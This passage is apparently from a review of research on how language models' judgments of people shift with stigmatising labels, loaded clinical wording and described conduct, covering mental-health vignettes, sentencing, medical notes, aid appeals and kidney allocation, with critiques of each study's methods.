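| Incompetence or incapacity | A man who hears voices is not ready to socialise | 4.5 |
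| Treating normal or cultural behaviour as illness | A man on a "clean eating" challenge shows signs of an eating disorder | 3 |
| Undesirability and otherness | A man's symptoms are a reason not to live next door to him | 5 |
| Burden on others | A woman who hears voices would be a challenge for a family | 3.5 |
| Stigma about treatment | A man who hears voices needs treatment, not company | 5 |

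The two missing categories were the belief that recovery is impossible and the belief that illness reflects weakness or poor character. The absence of the second is encouraging because one question was directly about whether the person's own bad character had caused the situation. Any prejudice the models showed was mostly about what the person might do or couldn't do. Sankar and colleagues caution that other questions might bring out the missing beliefs.

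Every model's reasoning contained stigma more often than its final answers did. One model was willing to have a depressed woman marry into the family because her condition was treatable, which implies that an untreatable condition would be a reason to refuse. Reasoning before answering made the final answers look better. Telling the model it was a therapist did too, but it made the reasoning worse. These comparisons count any passage with a severity of at least 2. With a threshold of 3, the gap between reasoning and answers remained for most models but nearly disappeared for the Llama models.

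The researchers tagged each stigmatising passage, so one response could receive several tags. Responses about eating disorders, bipolar disorder, alcohol dependence and schizophrenia tended to receive the most tags, and those about psychosis and borderline personality disorder the fewest. Assumptions of danger were concentrated in responses about schizophrenia and alcohol dependence. Moore and colleagues had found no stigmatising answers about the person with ordinary worries, but here three of the four models in the main comparison each received between 40 and 58 tags for that person. Each model wrote 42 responses per condition, so this is roughly one tag or more per response. Claude Opus 4.5, the fourth model, received 18. It also received the fewest for borderline personality disorder, with 21 against 25 to 37 for the others.

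Claude Opus 4.5 also tagged all the reasoning, including its own, so its good result calls for some caution. Clinicians who checked 100 examples found that 95% of its tags were right and that it had caught 92% of the stigma. But they saw its tags before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree.

A more serious problem is what the researchers counted as stigma. They wrote the eating disorder vignette to portray an eating disorder, but they tagged a model that recognised one for treating normal behaviour as illness, because wellness culture could explain the man's habits. The tag may be fair when a model is sure of the diagnosis, but the high count for eating disorders partly reflects correct recognition. They also tagged a model for doubting that a man with alcohol dependence would be a reliable colleague, although the vignette says that he has become unreliable with his family.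 The model was guessing about his work, but it had his described conduct as a basis.

The passages about danger are much better evidence of prejudice, because the vignette describes a withdrawn man who has threatened nobody. They show something like an interpretive effect, in which the model takes hearing voices as a sign of violence. A label in the prompt can't have caused this, since the prompts contained none. But the models often supplied one themselves. For example, they noted that a woman's symptoms fitted major depressive disorder before deciding whether to accept her. So leaving a diagnosis out of a file doesn't guarantee that a model will judge the person without it.

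Written reasoning is also weak evidence of what caused an answer, so some of the stigmatising passages may not have affected the models' choices, though they would still matter to a client who read them.

### The same crime with a different defendant

The sentencing test in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* reverses this design by keeping the conduct fixed and varying the role label. The defendant, either a doctor or a receptionist, systematically stole from patients. Five models decided whether the defendant was guilty and, if so, set a sentence. The table gives the average of ten valid answers per version, and the figure for people comes from earlier research.

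| Who judged | Receptionist, years | Doctor, years | Extra time for the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 3.05 | 3.21 | about 2 months |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 3.40 | 3.35 | about −1 month |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.08 | 3.14 | about 13 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.94 | 3.67 | about −3 months |
| People | | | about 8 months |

The fifth model, Claude Sonnet 4, never gave a usable sentence. Of the other four, only DeepSeek gave the doctor a much harsher sentence. The average difference was a little under three months, well below the figure for people, but DeepSeek's difference was larger than people's, and two models were slightly more lenient toward the doctor. The paper doesn't report how much the sentences varied from run to run, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

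Every defendant committed the same theft, so the experiment measures the label's effect for one act and can't compare it with the effect of conduct. It also doesn't isolate any residual effect of the label beyond the facts it implies. "Doctor" implies a position of trust and probably a good salary, and a judge might reasonably think both make stealing from patients worse. An experimenter could test whether the word itself has an effect by stating the same salary and duties in both versions and changing only the title.

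Two other cases in the same study tested the effect of prestige. In one, the defendant was a company accused of discriminating against its employees. The models awarded 1.6 to 3.1 times as much compensation when the company was prestigious, compared with about 3 times in the human benchmark. In the other, an expert witness from either Yale or Ohio State testified about a defendant's mental state, and the models rated the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10. Their ratings were 0.1 to 0.6 points higher when the witness came from Ohio State, the less prestigious university, compared with 1.5 points higher for people. The label here belonged to the witness, so it affected how the models judged the defendant only indirectly, through how much they trusted the testimony.

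The study also found that a model's ratings of someone's character can change even when the person's label and conduct stay the same. Lucia, a student, lends her iPad to a classmate, who returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. All five models rated Lucia's moral character higher when she was the victim, by between 0.5 and 1.9 points on a nine-point scale. People raise their ratings by about 0.5. This effect could influence an experiment that compares a refugee with a nurse, because "refugee" suggests that the person has suffered at the hands of others. Higher ratings for the refugee might then have little to do with any assumptions in the model about how refugees behave.

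### Credit for success and blame for failure

Both studies of mental health vignettes also asked models what had caused the person's situation, such as bad character, upbringing or genes. *Talent or Luck?* asks for the causes of success and failure. A model reads, for example, that someone has won a mathematics competition or failed a programming class, and chooses among four explanations: effort, ability, the difficulty of the task, and luck. The researchers combine the probabilities that the model assigns to these into one score:

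d = (effort + ability) − (difficulty + luck)

If a model gives 50% to effort, 20% to ability, 20% to difficulty and 10% to luck, d is (0.5 + 0.2) − (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.4. A positive d means the model attributes the outcome more to the person than to the situation, and a negative d means the reverse. A high d is therefore favourable to the person after a success and unfavourable after a failure.

The test has 140,000 prompts covering ten areas of life, such as education, sport and health care. The people in the prompts differ in gender, nationality, race and religion, conveyed partly by their names. Of the three open models tested, the smallest, Aya Expanse 8B, tended to attribute outcomes to difficulty and luck, while Qwen 32B and Llama 3.3 70B relied most on effort. These differences between models were clearer than any consistent bias between groups.

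The researchers conclude that models give marginalised groups less credit for success and more blame for failure, but their detailed results are more mixed. The models often blamed failure on the person when that person was Russian, French, German, Japanese or Korean, and these are not typically marginalised nationalities. In the simplest test, which presented one person at a time, the significance tests also compared each group's score with zero, not with another group's. A score of 0.3 for one group may therefore be significant while 0.2 for another isn't, even if the two groups don't reliably differ.

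In a version with two people, all three models tended to blame each man more when both failed at the same task than when he failed alone. They should have blamed each man less, because a second person's failure is some evidence that the task was hard. Models can therefore misjudge what an outcome shows for reasons that don't depend on any stereotype, and a study of labels would need to allow for this.

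If role labels replaced demographic groups, d would measure the interpretive effect. Suppose Daniel keeps a job for a year. If a model attributes this to his effort when his file lists him as a teacher, but to an easy job or a lenient employer when it lists him as an ex-convict, the label has changed what the model infers from his success.

### Combining several acts into one verdict

A person's file may describe a theft, a returned wallet and a year of steady work. Knowing how a model combines such acts without a label helps us judge how much a label should change its verdict. Zhang and colleagues tested the simplest rule, that a model adds up the value of each act.

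Their ratings work as they do in chess. Every act starts at 1,000 points. Each time a model says that the person who did one act is morally better than the person who did another, points pass from the losing act to the winning one, and an unexpected win transfers more points than an expected one. The researchers then built 160 profiles of people with two acts each and rated the profiles in the same way. If models simply add, a profile's rating should follow from the ratings of its two acts:

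profile rating = β × (rating of first act + rating of second act) + constant

Here β should be 1, but it ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 across the ten models, with an average of 0.86. Some of that shortfall comes from the rating method, which gave an average β of 0.97 even for an artificial judge that always added perfectly. After correction for this, the models' average was 0.89. So if one person's acts are worth 100 points more than another's in total, the gap between their profiles is only about 89 points.

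The larger departure from addition is the 35-point lead that people with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong had over people with two minor virtues, although the two groups' acts added up to almost the same total (2,119 against 2,120). On the researchers' scale, running into a burning building to save a stranger is an extreme virtue, while returning a lost wallet with the cash inside is a minor one. Punching a friend in an argument is a minor wrong. On the usual chess formula, a lead of 35 points means winning about 55% of the time:

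1 / (1 + 10^(−35/400)) ≈ 0.55

This advantage is modest, but it survived several checks, including one that allowed a curved relation between acts and profiles and one that dropped acts that had won or lost every comparison. The pattern was similar for wrongs. People with two minor wrongs ranked above people with an extreme wrong and a minor virtue, though this is weaker evidence because the two groups' totals matched less closely.

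People are less united about extreme acts. Twenty-five participants judged five pairs in which one person had an extreme virtue and a minor wrong and the other had two minor virtues. They agreed with the models' ranking 62% of the time, with an uncertainty range that includes 50%. When one person's acts were clearly better in total, they agreed with the models 91% of the time. In each of the five pairs, all ten models ranked the same person higher. Someone who asks several models for a second opinion on a man with a mixed record may therefore get the same answer from each, even though people disagree about the question.

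The experiment doesn't show whether models add or average, because each person has exactly two acts and the average is always half the total. The difference would matter for longer files. Suppose a rescue is worth 10 and a returned wallet is worth 4. A judge who adds would rate a man who had done both (14) above a man who had only made the rescue (10), while a judge who averages would rate him lower (7). If models average, a lawyer who lists every small kindness Daniel has done may weaken the case for him.

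No profile had a role label, so these results measure only the effect of conduct, but the same scale could be used to measure the effect of labels. A researcher could add "a thief" to some of the profiles and see how many points they lost. Adding it to profiles that already included a theft would measure the residual label effect. If the label also reduced the credit given for returning a wallet, people who had returned one would lose more points, which would be evidence of an interpretive effect.

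### Roles that belong to the user

A role can affect a moral rating even when it belongs to the person asking. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, users mentioned one of 20 jobs, talked neutrally about their work, and then asked how wrong an act was on a scale from 0 to 100. Across 12,000 conversations with two small models, the job changed the average rating of every act. The ratings for breaking the law differed by up to 36 points between jobs in GPT-4.1 mini and 22 in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These ratings tended to be higher when the user was a debt collector or repossession agent than when the user was a community organiser.

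None of the three senses of "outweigh" applies here, because the models weren't judging a person. But the effect could easily influence such a judgment. If a debt collector and a community organiser each paste in the same file and ask one of these models about Daniel's theft, the debt collector may get a harsher answer.

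## Credibility and care: patients described in loaded words

Doctors often read a colleague's notes about a patient before meeting the patient. The colleague may write that a man has severe pain or that he "claims" to have it, and may or may not mention why he missed an appointment. Researchers have changed such wording while keeping the medical findings the same. Their experiments resemble the one in which clinicians blamed "a substance abuser" more than a man "having a substance use disorder", but here the loaded wording runs through a whole note and the reader has to choose a treatment.

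### Doctors in training

*Artificial Intolerance* adapts a 2018 experiment to language models. In the original, 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) read about a 28-year-old man in severe pain from sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. One group read a neutral note, and the other read a loaded version with about 20 changes, mostly taken from real records. Readers of the loaded note had more negative attitudes to the man (20.3 against 25.1 on a scale from 7 to 35, where lower is more negative). Residents who read it also chose weaker pain treatment (4.7 against 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7). After judging the patient from the loaded note, many readers could still point out the phrases that made its writer seem hostile.

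In a later randomised trial, reported in *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees’ Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders*, Sheth, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave 366 medical students a neutral or loaded description of a patient in opioid withdrawal. Students who read the loaded version chose less effective treatment, but the wording explained only 1.3% of the variation in their choices. How much the students had been taught about addiction explained 3.3%, but this teaching was not randomly assigned, so students who sought out more of it may have differed in other ways.

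An effect is harder to find in real hospitals. *Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes* compared hospital stays in which doctors had used stigmatising language with stays in which they hadn't. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how often patients started medication for addiction, left against medical advice or came back within 30 days. With only 221 stays, the comparison could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the students' trial. The loaded terms were also mostly variants of "substance abuse", which is milder than the wording in the experiments.

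### The same patient in two notes

For the test on language models, clinical experts wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity and knee pain, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), and fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain that no laboratory test can confirm. They prepared 21 loaded replacements for each note, seven for each of three types. These examples come from the note on sickle cell disease.

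| Type | Neutral note | Loaded note |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Still has 10/10 pain | Is "insisting" that his pain is "still a 10" |
| Blame | Sometimes needs more oxycodone than prescribed | Often "overuses" oxycodone and runs out early |
| Maligning | Has 8–10 pain crises a year, which typically require opioids in the emergency department | Is "narcotic dependent" and often in the emergency department |

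The researchers tested notes with no replacements, with 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 replacements from the mixed pool, and with 1, 4 or 7 replacements of a single type. They paired each of the 15 versions with 128 combinations of name, age, gender and race, making 1,920 notes per condition. In the sickle cell notes, every patient was Black, and the researchers varied sexual orientation instead of race by changing the patient's partner.

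Nine models read the notes, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning or set it to the minimum. Each model chose one of four treatments, which for sickle cell disease ranged from a non-opioid painkiller to a large dose of a strong opioid. The least intensive option scored 0, the two middle options 50, and the most intensive 100.

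Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model chooses the most intensive option for half of the neutral notes and a middle option for the rest. Its score is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75. If loaded wording makes it choose the most intensive option for a quarter of the notes, a middle one for half and the least intensive for a quarter, its score falls to 50, so the effect of the wording is −25.

The models also completed a ten-item questionnaire designed to measure clinicians' attitudes to a patient. The items include how much the clinician respects the patient and how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort.

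### What changed in the models' answers

All nine models tended to choose less intensive treatment after reading loaded notes. A single loaded sentence produced a statistically significant change in both treatment and attitudes, and the effect grew as the researchers added more. Attitude scores fell in every model and for every condition. The effect on treatment varied much more, and some models barely changed their choices for some conditions.

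The wording that changed treatment most was different from the wording that changed attitudes most. The conditions and models with the largest changes also differed between treatment and attitudes.

| | Treatment | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Type of wording with the largest effect | Doubt | Blame |
| Condition with the largest effect | Fibromyalgia | Sickle cell disease |
| Most affected models | Qwen 3.5, DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
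| Least affected model | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

It makes sense that doubt would matter most for treatment, since a reader who doubts the pain has less reason to treat it. The researchers suggest that fibromyalgia was the most affected because a model has little evidence besides the patient's word. This would fit psychological evidence that people sometimes rely more on a category when other evidence is ambiguous. But the treatment options differed between conditions, so a 20-point drop for fibromyalgia may not mean the same as a 20-point drop for knee pain.

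The result for a single sentence is limited evidence, because a statistically significant effect can be small and the 128 versions of each note were nearly identical. The patient's demographics hardly affected the answers, so these versions are closer to repeats of one test than to 128 separate tests. The effect's steady increase with the amount of loaded wording is better evidence, as is its consistent direction across nine models from different companies.

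Wording had a far larger effect than the patient's name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation. The researchers conclude that the main source of unequal treatment by AI is shifting from demographics to language. However, the comparison is uneven, because changing the wording meant rewriting as many as 21 phrases, while changing the demographics meant altering a few words.

A model that ignores race could still recommend less treatment for Black patients if loaded wording influences its recommendations. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* found that hospital admission notes contained stigmatising language more often when the patient was Black than when the patient was white.

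### Information in the loaded phrases

The vital signs and laboratory results are the same in both versions, but some other facts differ, although the researchers say that they changed only the subjective framing. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient "sometimes" needs extra oxycodone, while in the loaded one he "frequently" overuses it. He swears at a nurse only in the loaded version. The neutral note explains that he couldn't get his last refill of another drug because he had moved to a place with poor access to transport. The loaded note mentions the move but calls him "poorly compliant" without giving the move as a reason.

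The fibromyalgia notes differ even more. The patient in the neutral version hopes medication will let him exercise, while in the loaded version he refuses to try exercise unless he gets the medication. The neutral version also sympathetically calls him "understandably frustrated", so some of the gap may come from its kind words rather than the loaded version's harsh ones. Treatment changed the most in this condition.

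Some of the change in the models' answers may therefore be a reasonable response to different conduct. Even a word such as "claims" can carry information. In the cirrhosis notes, the patient either "has remained" or "claims to have remained" abstinent from alcohol for 18 months. A doctor who writes "claims" may have smelled alcohol on him, or may just distrust people who used to drink. If the doctor is only expressing distrust, the word should not affect the answer. Nobody in this experiment had met the patient, so the word reflected no unstated evidence, but nothing in the note showed that to the models.

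It is much harder to argue that other replacements add information. Both obesity notes give the patient's body mass index as 40, so "morbidly obese" adds no measurement, only contempt or at least a colder tone. Substituting that phrase is close to a test of the residual label effect, but the researchers didn't report its effect separately, and it is only one of 21 phrases.

Hardly any of the loaded wording is a role label. None of the four fully loaded notes calls the patient an addict or an alcoholic. The closest is "narcotic dependent", which is an adjective. Most of the changes describe what the patient did in harsher words, such as "refused" a referral instead of "declined" it, or "failed" to start a therapy instead of "has not started" it. The experiment therefore mainly tests how loaded descriptions of conduct affect a model's judgment. It gives some reason to expect that a noun such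 as "addict" would matter too, but it doesn't show how much.

### Is more treatment better?

The scoring assumes that more care, or more of what the patient asked for, is better, which isn't obviously true. For a man with three months of knee pain, ordering a scan and referring him to a surgeon scores 100, while continuing his current treatment scores 0. Many doctors would probably wait before doing both. For sickle cell disease, the largest dose of opioids gets the top score, but a cautious doctor might give less to someone whose notes describe him as overusing them.

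This objection is only a partial defense of the models. If two notes contain the same relevant facts and a model recommends surgery after one and exercise after the other, at least one recommendation is wrong. The objection is strongest when combined with the previous one, because if the facts differ as well as the tone, there may be a good reason for the recommendations to differ.

The fall in attitude scores is also less revealing than it looks, because several of the questions ask what the patient is likely to do, such as fail to follow medical advice or abuse drugs. If a note says the patient is "noncompliant" and "overuses" oxycodone, a model that understands it should rate both as more likely. This may be why attitude scores fell everywhere while treatment didn't. The researchers infer that loaded wording damages a model's underlying representation of the patient, but they measured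 only its answers.

This explanation applies less to the questions about liking, empathy and respect, but it isn't clear what a model's answers to them mean. The 2018 experiment didn't use these questions to measure its human readers' attitudes, because the researchers thought the questions made little sense for an imaginary patient.

A crossed design would help with most of these problems. An experimenter could separately vary whether the patient took his medication and whether the note called him "noncompliant" or gave the number of missed doses.

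### Reasoning longer and rewriting the note

For each condition, the researchers tried two remedies on the model whose treatment choices had changed most. Having the model do the maximum amount of reasoning before answering reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The benefit shrank as the notes became more loaded, and at the highest levels there was almost no benefit for Gemini's decisions about cirrhosis.

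Having the model rewrite the note before deciding worked less well. The model received definitions of doubt, blame and maligning, with instructions to remove them from the note, keep every clinically important fact and add nothing. It then chose a treatment using its rewritten note. Neither remedy improved the attitude scores much.

The researchers think this happens because models struggle to recognise loaded wording even though it influences them. A study of 140 hospital notes supports this explanation. Columbia Nursing reports that ChatGPT found only about half of the stigmatising language in the notes, but scored between 2.7 and 3 out of 3 for rewriting it respectfully and accurately. So a model may fail to clean up a note mainly because it misses loaded phrases, rather than because it can't reword them.

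Missing facts may matter as much as tone. A model that reads only that the patient is often in the emergency department can't work out that he has 8–10 pain crises a year. It also can't tell from "poorly compliant" that he couldn't collect a refill. Even a perfect rewrite under these instructions would therefore leave some of the gap between the two notes, caused by missing information rather than tone. An experimenter could measure this remaining gap by having clinicians rewrite the loaded notes under the same rules and giving the results to the models.

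### AI drafts and the notes doctors sign

Language models now write medical notes as well as read them. Ambient tools listen to a consultation and draft a note, which the doctor edits and signs. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 drafted sections with the signed versions at one Californian health system. They searched both versions for 251 terms from a list of stigmatising language. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the drafted sections and 24.0% of the signed ones. Doctors removed 4,014 uses of these terms and added 7,253.

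Those percentages greatly overstate how much of the language is insulting. The most common term on the list is "control", which doctors routinely use in phrases such as "blood pressure control". The list also includes "non-alcoholic". The table shows how often some of the terms appeared.

| Term | AI drafts | Signed notes |
|---|---|---|
| control | 6,935 | 6,404 |
| believes | 3,440 | 3,251 |
| states | 360 | 1,674 |
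| failed | 201 | 413 |
| alcoholic | 137 | 201 |
| morbid obesity | 127 | 220 |
| substance abuse | 41 | 45 |

Even without the most innocent words, "control", "believes" and "states", the total rises by 29%, from 9,142 in the drafts to 11,787 in the signed notes, while the sections get only 2% longer. Doctors also added "apparently" 853 times, "refused" 109 times and "poor historian" (a patient who gives an unreliable account) 11 times. "Alcoholic" is the only term in the table that can be a role label, and some of its uses are probably adjectives, as in "alcoholic cirrhosis".

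The drafts contained somewhat less of this language than the notes doctors signed. One likely reason is that the tool works from the doctor's conversation with the patient, and a doctor is unlikely to say "poor historian" in front of the patient. The result therefore doesn't show that models choose kinder words when they write without such a conversation to work from. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reports that 35.4% of answers from 14 models to questions about alcohol and drug problems contained stigmatising language, and that better prompts reduced this to 6.3%.

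Estimates of how common such language is depend heavily on which terms are counted. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* used a much narrower list, limited to well-documented terms about diabetes, substance use and chronic pain, and found such language in only one in 40 admission notes.

### Finding loaded wording automatically

A hospital could use a model to flag loaded wording before a doctor signs the note. Researchers usually measure how well this works with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged passages that really are loaded) and recall (the share of loaded passages that the model flags):

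F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. Some studies calculate F1 separately for loaded and neutral text and report the average.

Much of the difficulty lies in finding the loaded words. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to classify short passages from maternity notes as stigmatising, favourable or neutral. It scored 0.34 when given only the passage, and 0.78 when the prompt also named the word to consider. Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025), in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, got a score of 0.86 from Gemma 2 without giving it any examples, but they had selected the sentences because each contained a suspicious term. Classifying preselected sentences is much easier than searching a whole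 note, which the rewriting remedy required.

Small models can miss stigmatising language and also flag neutral notes. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) reports tests of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 3,643 hospital notes. The model missed more than 80% of the stigmatising notes when the prompt contained no examples. With six examples, it caught up to 94% of them, but it also flagged more than half of the neutral notes. A doctor who received that many false warnings would probably start to ignore them.

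Training a model specifically for the task helps a great deal, but the model still does worse when stigmatising language is rare. Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, trained a small Llama model to find stigmatising language about addiction. It scored 0.98 on a set of notes from another health system, half of them stigmatising, and 0.76 on that system's full collection of 288,130 notes, of which only 2,072 counted as stigmatising.

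The base rate explains most of this drop. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 98% of stigmatising notes and 98% of neutral ones. In the full collection, it would correctly flag about 2,030 notes and wrongly flag about 5,720, so nearly three in four of its flags would be false.

Detectors may also learn how one kind of ward uses words. The best model that Landi and colleagues trained on maternity notes scored 0.96 on other maternity notes from the same health system, but 0.66 on emergency and general hospital notes from a different system. The clinicians judged "difficult" neutral in the maternity notes, where it described a delivery, but stigmatising elsewhere, where it described a patient with a history of alcohol abuse who gave an unclear account of himself.

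## Deservingness: refugees, displaced people and others in need

Someone's deservingness is how strong a claim to help other people think they have. It isn't the same as good character, since most people would pull a dishonest man out of a river. It isn't the same as need either, since people sometimes refuse help to someone who plainly needs it. In 2000, the sociologist Wim van Oorschot proposed that people judge deservingness by five criteria, now known by their initials as CARIN:

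- Control: could the person have prevented the hardship?
- Attitude: is the person grateful and undemanding?
- Reciprocity: has the person contributed to others, or are they trying to?
- Identity: is the person one of "us"?
- Need: how badly does the person need help?

Laenen and Roosma explain in *Who should get what and why?* that people also score whole groups, such as the elderly or the unemployed, on these criteria. A noun can therefore lead readers to assume how a person scores on most of the criteria before they know anything else about that person. The table lists some plausible assumptions.

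| | Refugee | Migrant | Homeless person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Had to leave | Chose to leave | May be to blame |
| Attitude | Should be grateful | Nothing definite | Nothing definite |
| Reciprocity | Hasn't contributed here yet | Came to work | Contributes little |
| Identity | Foreigner | Foreigner | Probably a fellow citizen |
| Need | High | Low | High |

Labels such as "refugee" and "migrant" can suggest things about a person that are false. A refugee may be a surgeon with savings, and a migrant may have left because a drought ruined his farm.

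People also make distinctions within a label. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) cites Passaro's argument that North American ideas about worth have put single men last among homeless people in getting help with housing. In an Italian experiment with pictures of refugees, Kulic, Clerici and colleagues (2026) found much more support for asylum requests when the pictures included children. Refugees from lower social classes also received more support, while religion and ethnicity made no significant difference.

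Good conduct doesn't always cancel the effect of the group a person belongs to. Reeskens and van der Meer (2019), in *The Inevitable Deservingness Gap*, asked 23,000 Dutch people what unemployment benefits various claimants should get. Claimants' efforts to find work and whether they were to blame for losing their job both mattered more than foreign origin. But favourable information on criteria other than origin did not close the gap between immigrants and natives.

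### "Refugee" against "migrant"

According to the CARIN criteria, "refugee" should attract more help than "migrant", because it implies that people have less control over their situation and greater need. People don't necessarily like refugees more, though. In 2023, Graf, Rubin and colleagues tested the words "migrant", "asylum seeker" and "refugee" in an experiment with 2,844 people in nine countries. Participants were happier to have migrants as neighbours, friends or partners than to have asylum seekers or refugees. The difference seemed to come from the benefits they expected migrants to bring, not from seeing refugees as a threat. Being called a refugee could therefore help someone who is applying for asylum but make it harder for them to rent a flat.

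Participants knew nothing else about the groups, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the nouns from that of the facts they imply. In uniaktuell's *Labels for Immigrants Can Shape Prejudice*, the researchers recommend explaining such labels, for example by stating why a group migrated. In two survey experiments in Hungary in 2015 and 2016, other parts of a question's framing could suppress even large wording effects.

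Describing refugees differently can change people's opinions even when the noun stays the same. AMES News' *Political rhetoric and refugees* (2025) reports an experiment with 9,800 people in the United States, Canada and Australia. Support for restrictions was higher when the text described refugees as "potential terrorists" and lower when it described them as "families fleeing violence". But both phrases concern what refugees have done or might do, so the experiment is evidence about alleged conduct more than about labels.

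No published experiment appears to give a language model identical facts about a "refugee" and a "migrant" and ask how much help each deserves. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) uses both words as personas in a test of academic subjects such as electrical engineering. The models' scores under the two personas were mostly close, but the test did not measure judgments about who deserves help.

### Persecution, a better job and a contract

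The closest substitute is Mao and Zhao's immigration experiment, in which each applicant gave a reason for coming to the United States. An applicant escaping persecution resembles a refugee, and one seeking a better job resembles an economic migrant, although the profiles used neither term. The reason varied independently of the other eight attributes.

GPT-4 was 15.6 percentage points more likely to admit an applicant escaping persecution than one joining family, and people were 11.6 points more likely to do so. The table adds other comparisons, calculated from Mao and Zhao's coefficients and rounded to whole points. The last column compares an applicant who has a contract with an American employer to one who will look for work after arriving.

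| Who chose | Persecution against joining family | Persecution against a better job | Contract against no job yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +12 | +21 | +30 |
| GPT-3.5 | −6 | +13 | +83 |
| GPT-4 | +16 | +65 | +98 |

GPT-4 favoured persecuted applicants over job seekers three times as strongly as people did, but it cared even more about the contract. Suppose it must choose between a persecuted applicant with no job yet and a job seeker with a contract, who are otherwise identical. Its coefficient for the contract is 4.39, and persecution is worth 0.31 − (−1.24) = 1.55 more than a better job. The job seeker therefore leads by 2.84, and GPT-4 would choose him about 94% of the time:

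1 / (1 + e^−2.84) ≈ 0.94

The same calculation gives 89% for GPT-3.5 and 54% for people. In CARIN terms, the models put far more weight than people did on what an applicant would contribute, relative to why they had to leave.

Some of this may come from how the question was worded. The prompt told the models to imagine they were immigration officers and asked which case was "better for admission", while the form for people asked whom they would personally prefer to see admitted. An officer might reasonably care more about a contract than a member of the public would. The calculation also assumes that the value of a contract doesn't depend on the applicant's reason for coming, an assumption Mao and Zhao did not test.

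### Dividing $10,000

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested deservingness more directly by asking 14 models to judge short first-person appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk wrote 75 appeals by hand, using 1.3 million GoFundMe fundraising campaigns as a guide. Each appeal had eight versions, with the name at the top changed to suggest a man or a woman who was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, making 600 in total.

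Each appeal gave one of five accounts of how the need arose. One request for rent had these versions:

| Account | What the person wrote |
|---|---|
| No cause | Money has been tight |
| Outside cause | Was laid off after months of weak sales |
| Own choice | Quit, hoping to find better work |
| Stigmatised cause | Was fired for missing shifts because of drinking |
| Stigmatised cause with change | The same, but is in treatment and over 30 days sober |

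The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked small groups of appeals, and divided $10,000 among the people in a group. They answered only in numbers, with reasoning turned off or kept short.

With five people in a group, an equal share is $2,000. On average, the models gave $469 more for an outside cause than for the person's own choice, and $691 more for the person's own choice than for a stigmatised cause. They gave $795 more if the person was said to be getting help or otherwise changing. Grok 4.20 raised that last average by giving $3,508 more, while the other 13 models averaged about $590.

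Names had much less effect. Even in the version of the task with the largest demographic differences, the average gap was $121 for race and $102 for gender. Lukk concludes that the cause of need matters several times more than demographics.

That comparison probably overstates the lead. The large effects of cause come from groups of appeals that were identical except for the cause, which makes the cause hard to miss. The $121 comes from groups in which people also described different situations. In a subset of appeals that mixed causes and situations in the same way, the median model gave only $165 more for an outside cause than for the person's own choice, and $100 more for a statement about change. Ratings of single appeals avoid this problem because the model has nothing to compare. In those ratings, the statement about change raised the score by about 0.26 points, while the largest racial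 difference was 0.09. So the cause still matters more than the name, but how much more depends heavily on the test.

The wording of the instructions matters too. When models were told to consider who was "most deserving of support", the $165 rose to $381 and the $100 rose to $467.

All of these differences come from described conduct, not role labels. The rent appeal says that someone lost a job through drinking but never calls that person an alcoholic. The experiment therefore shows that describing how a person is at fault can change the amount given, even when names hardly affect it. It does not show that such a description would outweigh a label like "addict" or "refugee".

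### Kidneys for patients who drank or smoked

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found almost the opposite pattern in decisions about kidney transplants. Its vignettes, adapted from an experiment with people, describe two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of harmful behaviour, while Patient B drank heavily, smoked or used drugs. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning.

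Models and people rated Patient B about equally responsible for the behaviour (averaging 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale). But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to Patient A. Models without extended reasoning did so in 24.7% of responses, and models with it in 9.4%. Most models nearly always chose to decide at random. The models also agreed more strongly than people that deciding on the basis of behaviour would be unfair (5.6 against 3.9 out of 7).

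The models did respond to differences in responsibility. Like people, they blamed Patient B less for missing out on a kidney if he had stopped the behaviour after his diagnosis. They also blamed him much less if he'd had no way to learn of the risk, which made little difference to people. Models without extended reasoning chose Patient A 37.4% of the time when Patient B had known the risk and 12.6% of the time when he couldn't have known.

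Models penalise fault when they share out money but not when they allocate a kidney. This may be partly because Patient B had always stopped the harmful behaviour before the models had to choose, and the vignettes treated the two patients as medically equal. In FairFund-Bench, drinking may also indicate future need, since someone who is still missing shifts may need rent again next month, and treatment makes that less likely. The models could therefore have been predicting whether the money would do lasting good instead of punishing anyone.

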